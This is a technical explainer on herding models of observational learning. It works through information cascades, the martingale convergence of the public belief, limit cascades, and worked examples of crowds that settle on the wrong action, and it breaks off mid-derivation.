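# Asymptotic learning in herding models: how a public belief can keep changing and never reach the truth

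## What would it mean for people who copy one another to learn the truth?

In economics, observational learning is the process by which people revise their beliefs after seeing what others do. Herding models are the simplest mathematical account of it. In these models, people decide one after another. Each person has some private evidence about which option is better and sees the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* founded the subject in 1992. Both showed that fully rational people can all end up making the same wrong choice, even when the group holds more than enough evidence to get it right.

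People in these models copy an earlier choice only because it is evidence about what the chooser knew. They have no other reason to conform, since there is no reward for matching the majority or penalty for dissent, as there would be with a telephone network or a dress code.

Banerjee's opening example has 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels her own tip for B and leaves her at 51 percent, so she also goes to A. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All 100 people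 eat at A, although the pooled tips would make it practically certain that B is better.

### The model

The standard version has two possible states of the world, 1 and 0, and two actions with the same names. For example, a new product may be worth adopting (state 1) or not (state 0). A person earns 1 if their action matches the state and nothing otherwise, so everyone picks the action that looks more likely to be right. Each person acts once, in a fixed order that everyone knows, after seeing every earlier action.

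Before acting, each person receives a private signal x. Signals follow the distribution F1 in state 1 and F0 in state 0, with densities f1 and f0. They are conditionally independent, meaning that once the state is given, one person's signal carries no information about another's. This assumption would fail if two people had read the same review. Everyone understands the whole setup and knows that everyone else does.

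Beliefs are easiest to follow as odds. Suppose an outside observer sees all the actions but none of the signals. The probability this observer assigns to state 1 is the public belief, and L is its odds, the probability of state 1 divided by the probability of state 0. A public belief of three quarters means L = 3. The notation comes from *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Information Cascades*, a 2010 paper by the economists Helios Herrera and Johannes Hörner.

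The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, l(x) = f1(x)/f0(x), which measures how much likelier x is in state 1 than in state 0. A person who arrives when the public odds are L and then receives x applies Bayes' rule, which in odds form is a single multiplication:

odds of state 1 after seeing x = l(x) × L

The odds take the simple form l(x)L because signals are conditionally independent, so the weight of x does not depend on what earlier people saw. Action 1 is the better bet when these odds exceed 1, so a person takes action 1 if l(x)L > 1 and action 0 if l(x)L < 1, with some convention for ties.

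Suppose that higher values of x are always better news about state 1, so that l(x) rises with x. Then a person is indifferent at a single cutoff signal c, where l(c)L = 1, and takes action 1 if their signal is above c. The cutoff falls as L rises, so when the public belief already favours state 1, a person may take action 1 even if their own signal is moderate evidence against state 1.

Now go back to the outside observer, who sees action 1 and can conclude only that the signal lay above c. That event has probability 1 − F1(c) in state 1 and 1 − F0(c) in state 0. The public odds therefore move to

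L+ = L × [1 − F1(c)] / [1 − F0(c)] after action 1, and

L− = L × F1(c) / F0(c) after action 0.

High signals are more common in state 1, so L+ is above L and L− is below it. Some information is lost at this step because the observer sees only the action. The observer has to give the same average weight to a person who barely preferred action 1 and a person who was nearly certain of it.

L can also be so high that l(x)L exceeds 1 for every signal a person could receive. Then no cutoff exists, and everyone takes action 1 in both states. Seeing someone take action 1 is therefore no evidence for either state, so L doesn't change.

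### Two matching actions

The binary-signal model of Bikhchandani and colleagues reaches that point very quickly. The public odds start at 1. Each signal is either high or low, and it is high with probability p > 1/2 in state 1 and 1 − p in state 0. A person who is indifferent tosses a fair coin.

If p = 0.7, a high signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a low signal has the inverse, about 0.43. The first person always follows their signal, so everyone can infer it from their action. If the signal is high, the first action is 1 and the public odds become about 2.33.

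The second person chooses action 1 if they also have a high signal, which raises the odds to 5.44. A low signal brings the odds back to exactly 1, and the second person tosses a coin. Action 1 from the second person is therefore weaker evidence than action 1 from the first, because the second person may have had a low signal and chosen by coin toss. The second person takes action 1 with probability 0.85 in state 1 and 0.65 in state 0, so observing it multiplies the public odds by 1.31, to 3.05.

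If the third person has a low signal, multiplying the odds of 3.05 by 0.43 gives 1.31, which is still above 1, so they take action 1 anyway. They would also take action 1 with a high signal, so an observer learns nothing from their choice and the odds stay at 3.05. The fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position, so their actions add no information either.

When the first two actions differ, the second person must have received the opposite signal from the first, and the coin toss must have gone against copying. The two signals cancel, so L returns to 1 and the third person is in the same position as the first.

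| First two actions (p = 0.7) | Chance in state 1 | Chance in state 0 | Public odds L afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 3.05 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.195 | 0.595 | 0.33 |
| one of each | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

The chance that a pair of people does not start a run of copying is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. After ten people, the chance that everyone is still using their own signal is below 0.1 percent, however noisy the signals are.

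How often does the crowd lock on to the right action? In state 1 a fresh pair does so with probability p(p + 1)/2, and with probability p(1 − p) the next pair gets another try. Summing over all the tries gives the formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derived:

chance that everyone ends up right = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

For p = 0.7, the crowd settles on the right action with probability about 0.753. One person acting alone would be right 70 percent of the time, so even an unlimited number of predecessors adds only about five percentage points, and roughly one crowd in four settles on the wrong action for good. The probability is 0.63 for p = 0.6 and 0.94 for p = 0.9. When p = 0.7, people who have not yet looked at their own signals put the odds that the crowd is right at 3.05, which is a probability of 0.753 and exactly the true value. They follow the crowd because their own signals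 are too weak to justify doing anything else.

The exact number depends on the assumption that indifferent people flip a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, assumes that they follow their own signals instead. Two matching actions then reveal two matching signals, and the chance of ending up right becomes p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 0.845 for p = 0.7. Learning still stops after two matching actions from a fresh start.

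If people can see the earlier signals as well as the earlier actions, every high signal multiplies the public odds by 2.33 and every low one divides them by 2.33, however many signals came before. In state 1, a hundred people will have around seventy high signals and thirty low ones, and the surplus of forty puts the odds above a hundred trillion to one. By the law of large numbers, L grows without limit in state 1 and shrinks to zero in state 0, so the public belief always converges to the truth. The order of the signals also stops mattering. Two high signals followed by two low ones leave the odds at 1, as do two low ones followed by two high. When only actions are visible, the first sequence leads everybody to take action 1 and the second leads everybody to take action 0.

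So the evidence exists, but people's actions don't reveal it. The third person could help everyone who comes later by acting on a low signal, but has no reason to, because doing so would lower their own chance of being right. Banerjee called this side effect the "herd externality".

Banerjee's model leads to a similar conclusion in a different way. The options are the numbers between 0 and 1, and only one of them pays anything. Each person receives a signal with probability α. The signal points to the correct option with probability β and otherwise to a random one. People without a signal copy someone who seems to have had one, and later arrivals cannot tell a copier from a person with independent evidence. Once the first two people have picked the same option, a third will choose it too, even if her own signal points to a different one. The probability that nobody ever finds the correct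 option, however large the population, is (1 − α)(1 − β)/[1 − α(1 − β)]. When α and β are both one half, this is one in three. If the same people chose without watching each other, about a quarter of them would find the correct option.

This result comes more from the payoff than from any shortage of options. A near miss earns nothing, so people have no reason to shift their choice slightly towards their own signal, and the choice does not show what they knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues made the same diagnosis in 1992, calling the payoff function "degenerate". Most later work builds on their own two-action model.

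### Herds, cascades and learning

In both 1992 papers, when people stop using their private signals, they all act alike and the public belief stops changing before it reaches certainty. Later work treats these as separate outcomes, and its results depend on how strong a private signal can be.

Signals are bounded if no signal is stronger than some fixed limit in either direction. In the binary model with p = 0.7, for example, the likelihood ratio is always between 0.43 and 2.33. Signals are unbounded if arbitrarily strong ones can occur in both directions, even if they are very rare. Signals that can be arbitrarily strong in only one direction are neither bounded nor unbounded. Whether signals are bounded or unbounded depends on the range of l(x), not the range of x, which may run from 0 to 1 in either case.

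In a cascade, the public belief is so strong that no private signal can change the action. The cascade region is the set of public beliefs for which this holds. With bounded signals, the public odds L are in this region when they are above 1 divided by the smallest possible likelihood ratio or below 1 divided by the largest. For p = 0.7, the edges are 2.33 and 0.43. One action moves the public odds exactly to an edge, and a second matching action moves them past it. With unbounded signals, there is no such region short of complete certainty, so a cascade can never start.

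In a herd, everyone from some person on takes the same action. A herd depends only on what people did, while a cascade depends on what they would have done with any signal they might have received. In this model a cascade always produces a herd, but a herd can form without a cascade. *Observational Learning*, an encyclopedia entry by Smith and Sørensen (2018), shows this with an example. Let x lie between 0 and 1, with density 2x in state 1 and 2(1 − x) in state 0. Then l(x) = x/(1 − x), which takes every positive value, so signals are unbounded. Starting from even odds, each action 1 in an unbroken run adds exactly 2 to the public odds, giving 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After fifty such actions L is 101. The fifty-first person will still take action 0 if the signal is below 1/102, and if that happens the public odds drop at once to about one half, so a single dissenter outweighs fifty predecessors.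 In state 1 such dissent becomes rare so quickly that, with probability one, it eventually stops. A herd then forms on the right action, even though each person would have acted differently on some signals.

The same case is an example of asymptotic learning, which means that the public belief converges to certainty in the true state with probability one. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that, in this model, asymptotic learning is equivalent to everyone from some person on taking the correct action with probability one, and also to the chance that the nth person is right tending to 1 as n grows. A herd can form on the correct action without asymptotic learning. In the binary model with p = 0.7, a correct herd forms about three times in four, but the public belief in the correct state never rises above 75.3 percent, and neither does the chance that the nth person is right.

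That leaves the limit cascade, in which the public belief approaches the edge of the cascade region for ever without entering it. The survey takes its example from Smith and Sørensen's *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000). Signals again lie between 0 and 1, with density 1 in state 0 and ½ + x in state 1. The likelihood ratio runs from ½ to 1½, so signals are bounded, and the upper part of the cascade region begins at odds of 2. Starting from even odds, a run of action 1 raises L to 1.25, then 1.44, then 1.58, and L keeps rising without reaching 2. People herd, although each of them could still have acted differently on a different signal. The public belief in state 1 approaches only two thirds, and the action people have settled on may be wrong.

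The encyclopedia entry counts convergence to the truth as a limit cascade, since with unbounded signals certainty is the edge of the cascade region, but the survey uses the term only for cases where the crowd can end up wrong. The narrower definition is more useful because the broader one covers both learning the truth and failing to learn it.

Learning can fail even without a cascade, although the early models made cascades look like the whole problem. In a limit cascade, actions never stop carrying information, and the public belief approaches the cascade region without ever entering it. Herrera and Hörner warn in the first footnote of their paper that learning fails whether the belief enters that region or only approaches it forever. The public belief always converges in this model, but its limit may not be the truth. It is much harder to see how an endless supply of informative actions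 can fail to reveal the truth, or which kinds of private signal allow this.

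## Must the public belief settle down?

The public belief must settle down because it is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the usual example. The public belief has this property because an observer who sees only the past actions and expects the next one to raise the probability of state 1 would already have raised that probability.

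For the herding model this takes a few lines to check. Write q for the public belief and c for the cutoff. The observer expects to see action 1 with probability

A = q[1 − F1(c)] + (1 − q)[1 − F0(c)].

By Bayes' rule, the belief moves to q[1 − F1(c)]/A after action 1 and to qF1(c)/(1 − A) after action 0. Weighting each of these by its probability and adding them gives

q[1 − F1(c)] + qF1(c) = q.

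In the binary model with p = 0.7, the public belief after a first action 1 is 0.7. The second person takes action 1 with probability 0.79, which moves the belief to 0.753, and action 0 with probability 0.21, which moves it back to 0.5. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.7.

The martingale convergence theorem states that a martingale that stays between two fixed numbers converges with probability one. A betting argument shows why, using a hypothetical ticket that pays 1 if the state is 1 and nothing otherwise, and whose price always equals the public belief. A trader buys a ticket whenever the price is 0.4 or less and sells it once the price is 0.6 or more. Every completed round trip earns at least 0.2, and the only possible loss is on a ticket still unsold at the end, which cost at most 0.4. But the price is a martingale, so no trading rule has a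 positive expected profit. The expected number of round trips therefore cannot exceed two, and the probability of infinitely many is zero. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, however close together, so the price cannot keep swinging between two levels forever. Since it also stays between 0 and 1, it must converge.

"With probability one" allows exceptions. In the binary model, every successive pair of people could disagree, and the public odds would then keep jumping away from 1 and back forever, but the probability of this is zero.

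*Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) identifies the limit of the public belief as the probability that someone who had seen the infinite record of actions would give to each state. The limit is therefore accurate as a probability. If it puts probability q > 1/2 on state 1, action 1 is wrong with probability 1 − q. The limit also equals the starting belief on average, which *Moral Inversion* (2026) includes in what it calls "a standard result".

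The public belief can converge even if the crowd learns little. A belief that starts at one half could end at 0 or 1 with equal probability, which would be asymptotic learning. It could also end at 0.753 or 0.247, as in the binary model, or stay at one half if the signals were worthless. The belief is a martingale and converges in all three cases.

### How wrong the crowd can be

The calculation so far assumes an observer who doesn't know the state. Someone who knew it could partly predict the public belief. In the binary model in state 1, the first action moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.7 with probability 0.7 and to 0.3 with probability 0.3, so the belief after that action is 0.58 on average. Given the state, the belief therefore tends to drift towards the truth.

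The odds against the truth have no such drift. In state 1 these odds are 1/L, which is the quantity that Smith and Sørensen follow. Action 1 occurs with probability 1 − F1(c) and multiplies them by [1 − F0(c)]/[1 − F1(c)]. Action 0 occurs with probability F1(c) and multiplies them by F0(c)/F1(c). The probabilities cancel, and the expected next value is

(1/L) × {[1 − F0(c)] + F0(c)} = 1/L.

By the same calculation, L itself is a martingale in state 0.

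This second martingale limits how often crowds can be badly misled. Suppose we follow the odds against the truth and stop as soon as they reach K times their starting value. Stopping a fair game early does not make it favourable, so the expected odds when we stop are no higher than the starting odds. Crowds that reach the target have odds of at least K times the starting value, and the rest have odds of at least zero. The fraction of crowds that ever reach the target is therefore at most 1/K.

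If the public belief starts at even odds, the chance that belief in the wrong state ever reaches 99 percent is at most 1 in 99, and the chance that it ever reaches 99.9 percent is at most 1 in 999. Complete certainty in the wrong state would require passing every such level, so it has probability zero.

Under the bound, a crowd of rational people will rarely be both wrong and very confident, but it can still be mildly wrong quite often. In the binary model with p = 0.7, the odds against the truth reach 3.05 in 24.7 percent of crowds, and the bound allows up to 32.8 percent. The two figures differ because crowds that settle on the right answer never become certain. They stop with odds of 0.33 against the truth, and the average over all crowds is 0.247 × 3.05 + 0.753 × 0.33, which is 1, the starting value.

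### How much the belief can move

The martingale property also limits the total movement of the belief. Take two steps, from q0 to q1 and then to q2. The squared distance between the start and the end is

(q2 − q0)² = (q1 − q0)² + (q2 − q1)² + 2(q1 − q0)(q2 − q1).

Whatever the first step was, the expected second step is zero, so the last term averages out to zero. The cross terms vanish in the same way for any number of steps. Writing q∞ for the limit of the belief, we get

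expected sum of all squared steps = expected value of (q∞ − q0)².

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, express the right-hand side as a loss of uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by q(1 − q), which is largest at one half and zero at certainty, and show that the expected sum of squared steps equals the expected fall in this quantity. In their example, a person watches two fair coins land and wants to know whether both will be heads. The belief starts at 1/4. If the first coin is tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, a squared step of 1/16. If the first coin is heads, the belief rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 0 or 1, and the squared steps sum to 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

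If the public belief starts at 0.5, the expected total of its squared changes is at most 1/4. Asymptotic learning would make the expected total equal to 1/4, because the belief would have to end at 0 or 1. In the binary model with p = 0.7, it is only about 0.064, the square of the distance from 0.5 to 0.753.

A finite total can still contain infinitely many steps. Steps of 1/10, 1/20, 1/40 and so on never stop, yet their squares add up to only 1/75. So a belief that changes after every action may be covering very little ground, and the fact that it is still moving is not evidence that it will reach the truth. (Small squares would not be enough to prove convergence on their own. The squares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a finite sum, but steps of those sizes in the same direction would add up without limit. A martingale cannot do this because its steps are unpredictable.)

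Augenblick and Rabin also use the identity to test whether people update rationally. If a rational person starts with a belief of one half, the total squared movement of that belief has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5, since a higher chance would push the average movement above one quarter. They applied the idea to more than three thousand forecasters of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20 percent more movement than the forecasters' gain in certainty could justify. Convergence is proved for rational people who understand the model, and actual forecasters seem to change their beliefs somewhat more than such people would.

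### Where the belief can come to rest

If signals are smoothly distributed, the public odds L can't converge to a value L* strictly between the two edges of the cascade region. At L*, some signals lead to action 1 and others to action 0, so both actions are informative. Action 1 multiplies the odds by a factor above 1, and action 0 multiplies them by a factor below 1. Because signals are smoothly distributed, these factors change only slightly when L changes slightly. Every action taken near L* therefore changes the odds by at least some fixed percentage, which prevents them from converging to L*.

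The limit must therefore be a point where further actions provide no new information. In Smith and Sørensen's version of this condition, each action at a limit either has zero probability or leaves the odds unchanged. Both parts matter at the upper edge of the cascade region. As L approaches that edge from below, action 1 becomes almost certain and moves the odds less and less. Action 0 would still move them a long way, but its probability shrinks to zero.

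With discrete signals the factors can jump, so the continuity argument needs more care. Chen proves the result without assuming smooth signals and for more than two states. At the limit, some action is best before a person looks at their private signal and remains best after almost any signal they could receive, so private signals have no value to anyone.

When signals are bounded, these resting points fall short of certainty, and the public belief can't move far beyond them. Let m be the smallest possible likelihood ratio and M the largest. If the public odds start outside the cascade region, they are at most 1/m before any action that still carries information, and one action can multiply them by at most M, so they can never exceed M/m. In the binary model with p = 0.7, the odds can't exceed 5.44, which is a public belief of 84.5 percent, and by symmetry the belief can't fall below 15.5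 percent. The belief therefore converges with probability one, but in neither state can it converge to certainty in the truth.

It is therefore wrong to say that the belief "fails to converge" when learning fails in the standard model. The conclusion of *Observational Learning* says that "beliefs might never settle down", although the entry has already proved that they converge. The remark is true only in the sense that the belief may keep changing for ever, by smaller and smaller amounts. The belief can fail to converge only in a different model, such as one where people misjudge each other's information. The public belief is then no longer a martingale, as *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) points out, and in the model of Bohren (2016) it can oscillate for ever.

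### Why a herd always forms

If the public belief settles, people must also eventually stop switching between the two actions. Smith and Sørensen show this with what they call the overturning principle: after seeing someone act, a successor with no private signal would copy the action.

To prove it, suppose a person takes action 1 when the public odds are L. Their signal x must have satisfied l(x)L ≥ 1. The observer knows only that x was above the cutoff c, so the new public odds L+ are the average of l(x)L over all signals above c, weighted by how often each occurs in state 0. Every value in the average is at least 1, so L+ is too. Similarly, the odds after action 0 are at most 1. Less formally, the predecessor faced the same choice with the same public history and also had a private signal, so someone without a signal can do no better than follow them.

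A single action 0 therefore brings the public odds down to 1 or below, however long the preceding run of action 1, as in the earlier example with unbounded signals.

Suppose that both actions occurred infinitely often. The public odds would then be at least 1 infinitely often and at most 1 infinitely often, and since they converge, their limit would be 1. But at even odds everyone follows their own signal, so the next action is informative and the odds cannot settle at 1. Endless switching therefore has probability zero, and from some person on everyone takes the same action. Chamley (2010), in *Cascades and Herds*, also concludes that a herd always forms eventually.

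The proof never assumes a cascade, which may seem odd. If every person in the herd could still break it, why does nobody do so in an endless line of people? Because the probability of dissent can fall fast enough. In the same example with unbounded signals, suppose that the state is 1 and everyone so far has taken action 1. The first person breaks the run with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/16, the third with probability 1/36, and the nth with probability 1/(4n²). The chance that nobody ever breaks it is

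(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/36)… = 2/π, or about 0.64.

In state 1, nobody ever takes action 0 in nearly two thirds of crowds, and after fifty actions of 1 in a row, the chance that anyone ever will is about half a percent. In state 0, the nth person breaks a run of action 1 with probability 1/n − 1/(4n²). These probabilities sum to infinity, so someone is certain to break the run eventually.

Herds can also form when people don't act one at a time. *Social Learning Equilibria* (Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues, 2012) proves that they form in a much wider class of settings. Roughly, two conditions are enough: people can be ranked, with ties allowed, so that each knows the actions of everyone ranked no higher, and each person's signal is almost independent of almost all the others, given the state.

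Mossel and colleagues also give a lower bound on a herd's accuracy. If a private signal alone can raise a person's belief in either state to at most 1 − β, the herd is right with probability at least 1 − β. In the standard model starting from even odds, this follows from the possible limits of the public belief. When a herd forms on action 1, the limit is at or above the threshold for a cascade, where the public belief is just strong enough to cancel the strongest contrary signal. For p = 0.7 that threshold is 70 percent, and because the limit is accurate as a probability, the herd must be right at least 70 percent of the time. The actual figure is 75.3 percent.

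## How can a belief change at every step and stop short of the truth?

A belief can keep changing and still stop short of the truth if the changes shrink fast enough. *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2007) uses a family of signals that makes each change easy to calculate. It is mainly about people who cannot see when others decline to act, but the formulas are simpler in the standard model, where everyone sees every action.

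### Halfway to the edge

The signals lie between 0 and 1, with distributions

F1(x) = (e^(ax) − 1)/(e^a − 1) in state 1, and

F0(x) = (e^a − e^(a(1−x)))/(e^a − 1) in state 0.

The positive number a sets how informative the signals are. The likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two distributions' densities, l(x) = e^(a(2x−1)). It rises from e^(−a) at x = 0 to e^a at x = 1, and a signal of one half is neutral. The signals are therefore bounded, and the edges of the cascade region are at public odds of e^a and e^(−a).

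Logarithms make the arithmetic easier. Let y be the logarithm of the public odds divided by a, so that L = e^(ay). Even odds correspond to y = 0, and the two edges are at y = 1 and y = −1. A person is indifferent when l(c)L = 1, which now reads a(2c − 1) + ay = 0, so the cutoff is

c = (1 − y)/2.

An observer who sees action 1 multiplies the public odds by

[1 − F1(c)]/[1 − F0(c)] = (e^a − e^(ac))/(e^(a(1−c)) − 1) = e^(ac).

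The last step works because the numerator is e^(ac) times the denominator. So y rises by c, to y + (1 − y)/2 = (y + 1)/2. Action 0 multiplies the odds by F1(c)/F0(c) = e^(−a(1−c)), so y falls by 1 − c, to (y − 1)/2.

Action 1 moves y half of the remaining distance to 1, and action 0 moves it half of the remaining distance to −1. If y starts between −1 and 1, every action changes it, but no action can bring it to either edge. A cascade therefore never begins, and everyone in the line, however late they arrive, would choose action 1 on some signals and action 0 on others. Herrera and Hörner later worked out which signal distributions keep the belief out of the cascade region in this way.

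The rule also shows how the public belief combines past actions. If action 1 counts as +1 and action 0 as −1, then starting from even odds, y is half the latest action, plus a quarter of the one before, an eighth of the one before that, and so on back to the first. No two histories give the same total, so an observer who knew only the public belief could reconstruct every action taken so far. When learning fails in this example, the cause is therefore not a loss of information about past actions.

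The latest action also outweighs all the earlier ones combined. This is reasonable because someone who breaks a run of matching actions must have had a strong signal.

### A run of matching actions

The table uses a = ln 3, which makes the strongest signals three times as likely in one state as in the other. The public odds are then 3^y, and the edges of the cascade region are at odds of 3 and 1/3, or public beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25. The crowd starts at even odds, and everyone so far has taken action 1.

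| Actions of 1 so far | Public belief in state 1 | Next person's cutoff | Chance they take action 0, in state 1 | Chance they take action 0, in state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1/2 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 1 | 0.634 | 1/4 | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 0.695 | 1/8 | 7.4% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 0.723 | 1/16 | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0.737 | 1/32 | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.7498 | 1/2048 | 0.03% | 0.08% |

The public belief rises toward 0.75 with each action of 1, but it doesn't get there at once because somebody may still take action 0. After four actions of 1, an observer who doesn't know the state expects a fifth with probability 97.4 percent, which would raise the belief by only 0.007, to 0.744. With probability 2.6 percent, the next person takes action 0 instead, and the belief drops by 0.245, to 0.491. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and loss cancel, as they must because the public belief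 is a martingale.

This balance also explains why the upward steps shrink. By the overturning principle, a dissenter cancels the whole run, so the possible loss stays close to a quarter. The chance of dissent roughly halves with each matching action, so the upward step must roughly halve too.

### One crowd in four is wrong

Action 1 moves y by (1 − y)/2 and action 0 moves it by (1 + y)/2. Because the belief converges, the steps taken must shrink to zero, which happens only if y approaches 1 or −1. The public belief therefore converges to 0.75 or 0.25. Since it starts at 0.5 and its limit must average 0.5, the two limits are equally likely.

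The chance of a wrong herd follows from the second martingale, the odds against the truth. These start at 1. They approach 1/3 if the crowd settles on the right action and 3 if it settles on the wrong one, and they never leave the range between those values, so their limit must also average 1. If w is the chance of a wrong herd, then

3w + (1 − w)/3 = 1,

and w is exactly 1/4.

For other values of a, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^a) that the crowd settles on the wrong action. With weak signals, such as a = 0.25, this is about 44 percent. If the strongest signals are 99 times likelier in one state than in the other, it is 1 percent. The halving rule for y is the same for every a, so better signals move the edges closer to certainty but don't change how the belief approaches them.

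With a = ln 3, the first person is right 63.4 percent of the time, the second 66.6 percent and the third 68.9 percent, and the figure approaches 75 percent for later people. Someone who acted alone after drawing one of the strongest possible signals would also be right 75 percent of the time, so seeing the choices of an infinite line of predecessors is no more useful than drawing one such signal. Mossel and colleagues proved a lower bound on a herd's accuracy that is also 75 percent for these signals, so this crowd is as inaccurate as the bound allows.

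A crowd that stops learning altogether can do just as well as this one. In one such crowd, everyone has a binary signal that is right 63.4 percent of the time, as accurate as the first person's choice above, and people follow their own signals when indifferent. Each signal multiplies or divides the odds by the square root of 3. Starting from even odds, two matching actions bring the public odds to 3 or 1/3, and a cascade begins. This crowd is also right exactly 75 percent of the time, so the first crowd ends up no better informed, even though its actions carry information forever.

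### Crowds that are wrong from the start

The table also gives the chance that nobody ever takes the right action. Suppose the state is 0. The first person takes action 1 with probability 0.366, the second then does so with probability 0.640, the third with probability 0.808, and so on. The chance that everyone takes action 1 is the product

0.366 × 0.640 × 0.808 × 0.900 × 0.949 × …,

which settles at about 0.154. In state 1, the chance that everyone takes action 1, which is now the right action, is

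0.634 × 0.842 × 0.926 × 0.964 × 0.983 × …,

or about 0.461.

The second figure is exactly three times the first because an unbroken run raises the public odds from 1 to 3, and by Bayes' rule the ratio of the two chances must equal the factor by which the odds rise. Herrera and Hörner prove the corresponding result for an endless run of refusals, for any bounded signals in the standard model. They also show that hiding the refusals leaves this ratio unchanged, although it can change both chances.

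In about 61 percent of crowds, everyone makes the same choice from the first person on. Crowds settle on the wrong choice 25 percent of the time. This includes the 15.4 percent of all crowds in which nobody ever chose correctly and the 9.6 percent in which at least one person did before the crowd settled.

### How much learning takes place

Augenblick and Rabin's identity lets us calculate how far the crowd falls short of full learning. Both possible limits of the public belief are 1/4 away from where it started, so the expected sum of its squared steps is 1/16. Full learning would require an expected sum of 1/4, four times as much. By their measure, uncertainty falls from 0.25 toward 0.1875 but never below it.

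Most of this movement comes early. The first two actions account for nearly half of the expected total, and the infinitely many actions after them share the rest. In a crowd that never breaks its run, the squared steps add up to just 0.023. (Crowds that change direction have larger totals, because every switch involves a big step.)

### Why endless evidence adds up to so little

With a = ln 3, the first action of 1 multiplies the public odds by 3^(1/2), or 1.73. The second multiplies them by 3^(1/4), or 1.32, the third by 3^(1/8), or 1.15, and the fourth by 3^(1/16), or 1.07. Each factor is the square root of the one before. The exponents 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so an infinite run of 1s multiplies the odds by 3 in total. If every action were as informative as the first, ten of them would multiply the odds by 243.

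People learn less from each successive matching action because those who act later follow the crowd on a wider range of signals, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey. The first person takes action 1 only if their signal is in the upper half of the range. After four actions of 1, the fifth person also takes action 1 unless their signal is in the lowest 1/32 of the range. Someone who sees this fifth action learns only that the signal was not in that lowest 1/32, which was likely in either state.

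A decline of this kind doesn't have to prevent learning. In the earlier example with unbounded signals, successive actions of 1 multiply the public odds by 3, 1.67, 1.4, 1.29 and so on. These factors also approach 1, but their product grows without limit. Learning depends on how quickly the evidence weakens, and in the present example it weakens too quickly for the product to exceed 3.

The evidence weakens at this rate because the chance of dissent falls at the same rate. Seeing someone take action 1 is informative only because they might have taken action 0, and would have been more likely to do so in state 0. Once dissent is rare, the percentage by which a matching action raises the odds is close to the difference between the chances of dissent in the two states. After four actions of 1, the chance of dissent is 5.1 percent in state 0 and 1.7 percent in state 1, a difference of 3.3 points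 before rounding, and a fifth action of 1 raises the odds by 3.5 percent.

The chances of dissent along an unbroken run add up to about 1.39 in state 0 and 0.67 in state 1. Because these sums are finite, a wrong run can last forever. They also limit how convincing even an endless run can be, since conformity is weak evidence when dissent was unlikely.

### Must a dissenter eventually come?

Even in an infinite line, it is possible that nobody ever receives a signal strong enough to break a wrong herd, because the chance of dissent can shrink too quickly as the herd grows. If that chance stayed above some fixed level, somebody would eventually dissent. With a 1 percent chance per person, for instance, the probability of no dissent would be about 0.004 percent over a thousand people and zero over an infinite line. In the example, the chance roughly halves with each matching action. Suppose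 the state is 0 and the first ten people have all wrongly taken action 1. The next person dissents with a probability of about 0.08 percent, the one after with 0.04 percent, then 0.02 percent, and so on. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and these add up to about 0.16 percent. So the probability that anyone later in the line breaks this run is at most about one in six hundred.

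| Wrong actions in a row so far | Chance that anyone ever breaks the run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.16% |

If the run reaches twenty people, the chance that anyone will ever break it is below two in a million, so more time makes almost no difference. Smith and Sørensen found the same kind of stability in many models of Bayesian learning, where a belief that is near a resting point may well converge there.

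Good evidence keeps arriving even in a wrong herd. In state 0, 63.4 percent of people have a signal that favours state 0, and this share is the same for the thousandth person as for the first. But hardly anyone in a wrong herd has a signal strong enough to outweigh the public belief. After ten wrong actions the public odds are 2.997, and the strongest possible signal against state 1 divides them by 3, which leaves 0.999. Even the rare person who dissents is therefore almost indifferent between the two actions. In the earlier unbounded example, much stronger signals can still occur, and a wrong run is certain to end.

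Even when someone breaks a wrong run, the crowd may not stay on the right action. After four wrong actions and one dissent, the public belief is 0.491, almost back where it started. The crowd may change direction several more times before it settles, and the probability that it settles on the right action is now 76 percent, compared with 75 percent at the beginning.

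## When does learning stop outright, and when does it only fade?

With bounded signals, the crowd's belief never reaches the truth, but learning may stop outright, as in the binary model, or only fade, as in the example with the halving rule. Herrera and Hörner proved that smoothly distributed signals can also produce cascades, so the difference between two-valued and continuous signals does not explain which of the two happens. Their condition concerns whether a crowd that starts out more confident in state 1 than another is still the more confident one after both see the same action.

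### The odds after an action

The condition comes from rewriting the updating formulas. A person at the cutoff c is indifferent, so l(c)L = 1 and the public odds before the action are L = 1/l(c). Putting this into the formula for the odds after action 1 gives

L+ = [1/l(c)] × [1 − F1(c)]/[1 − F0(c)] = 1/H(c), where H(x) = l(x) × [1 − F0(x)]/[1 − F1(x)].

The same substitution for action 0 gives

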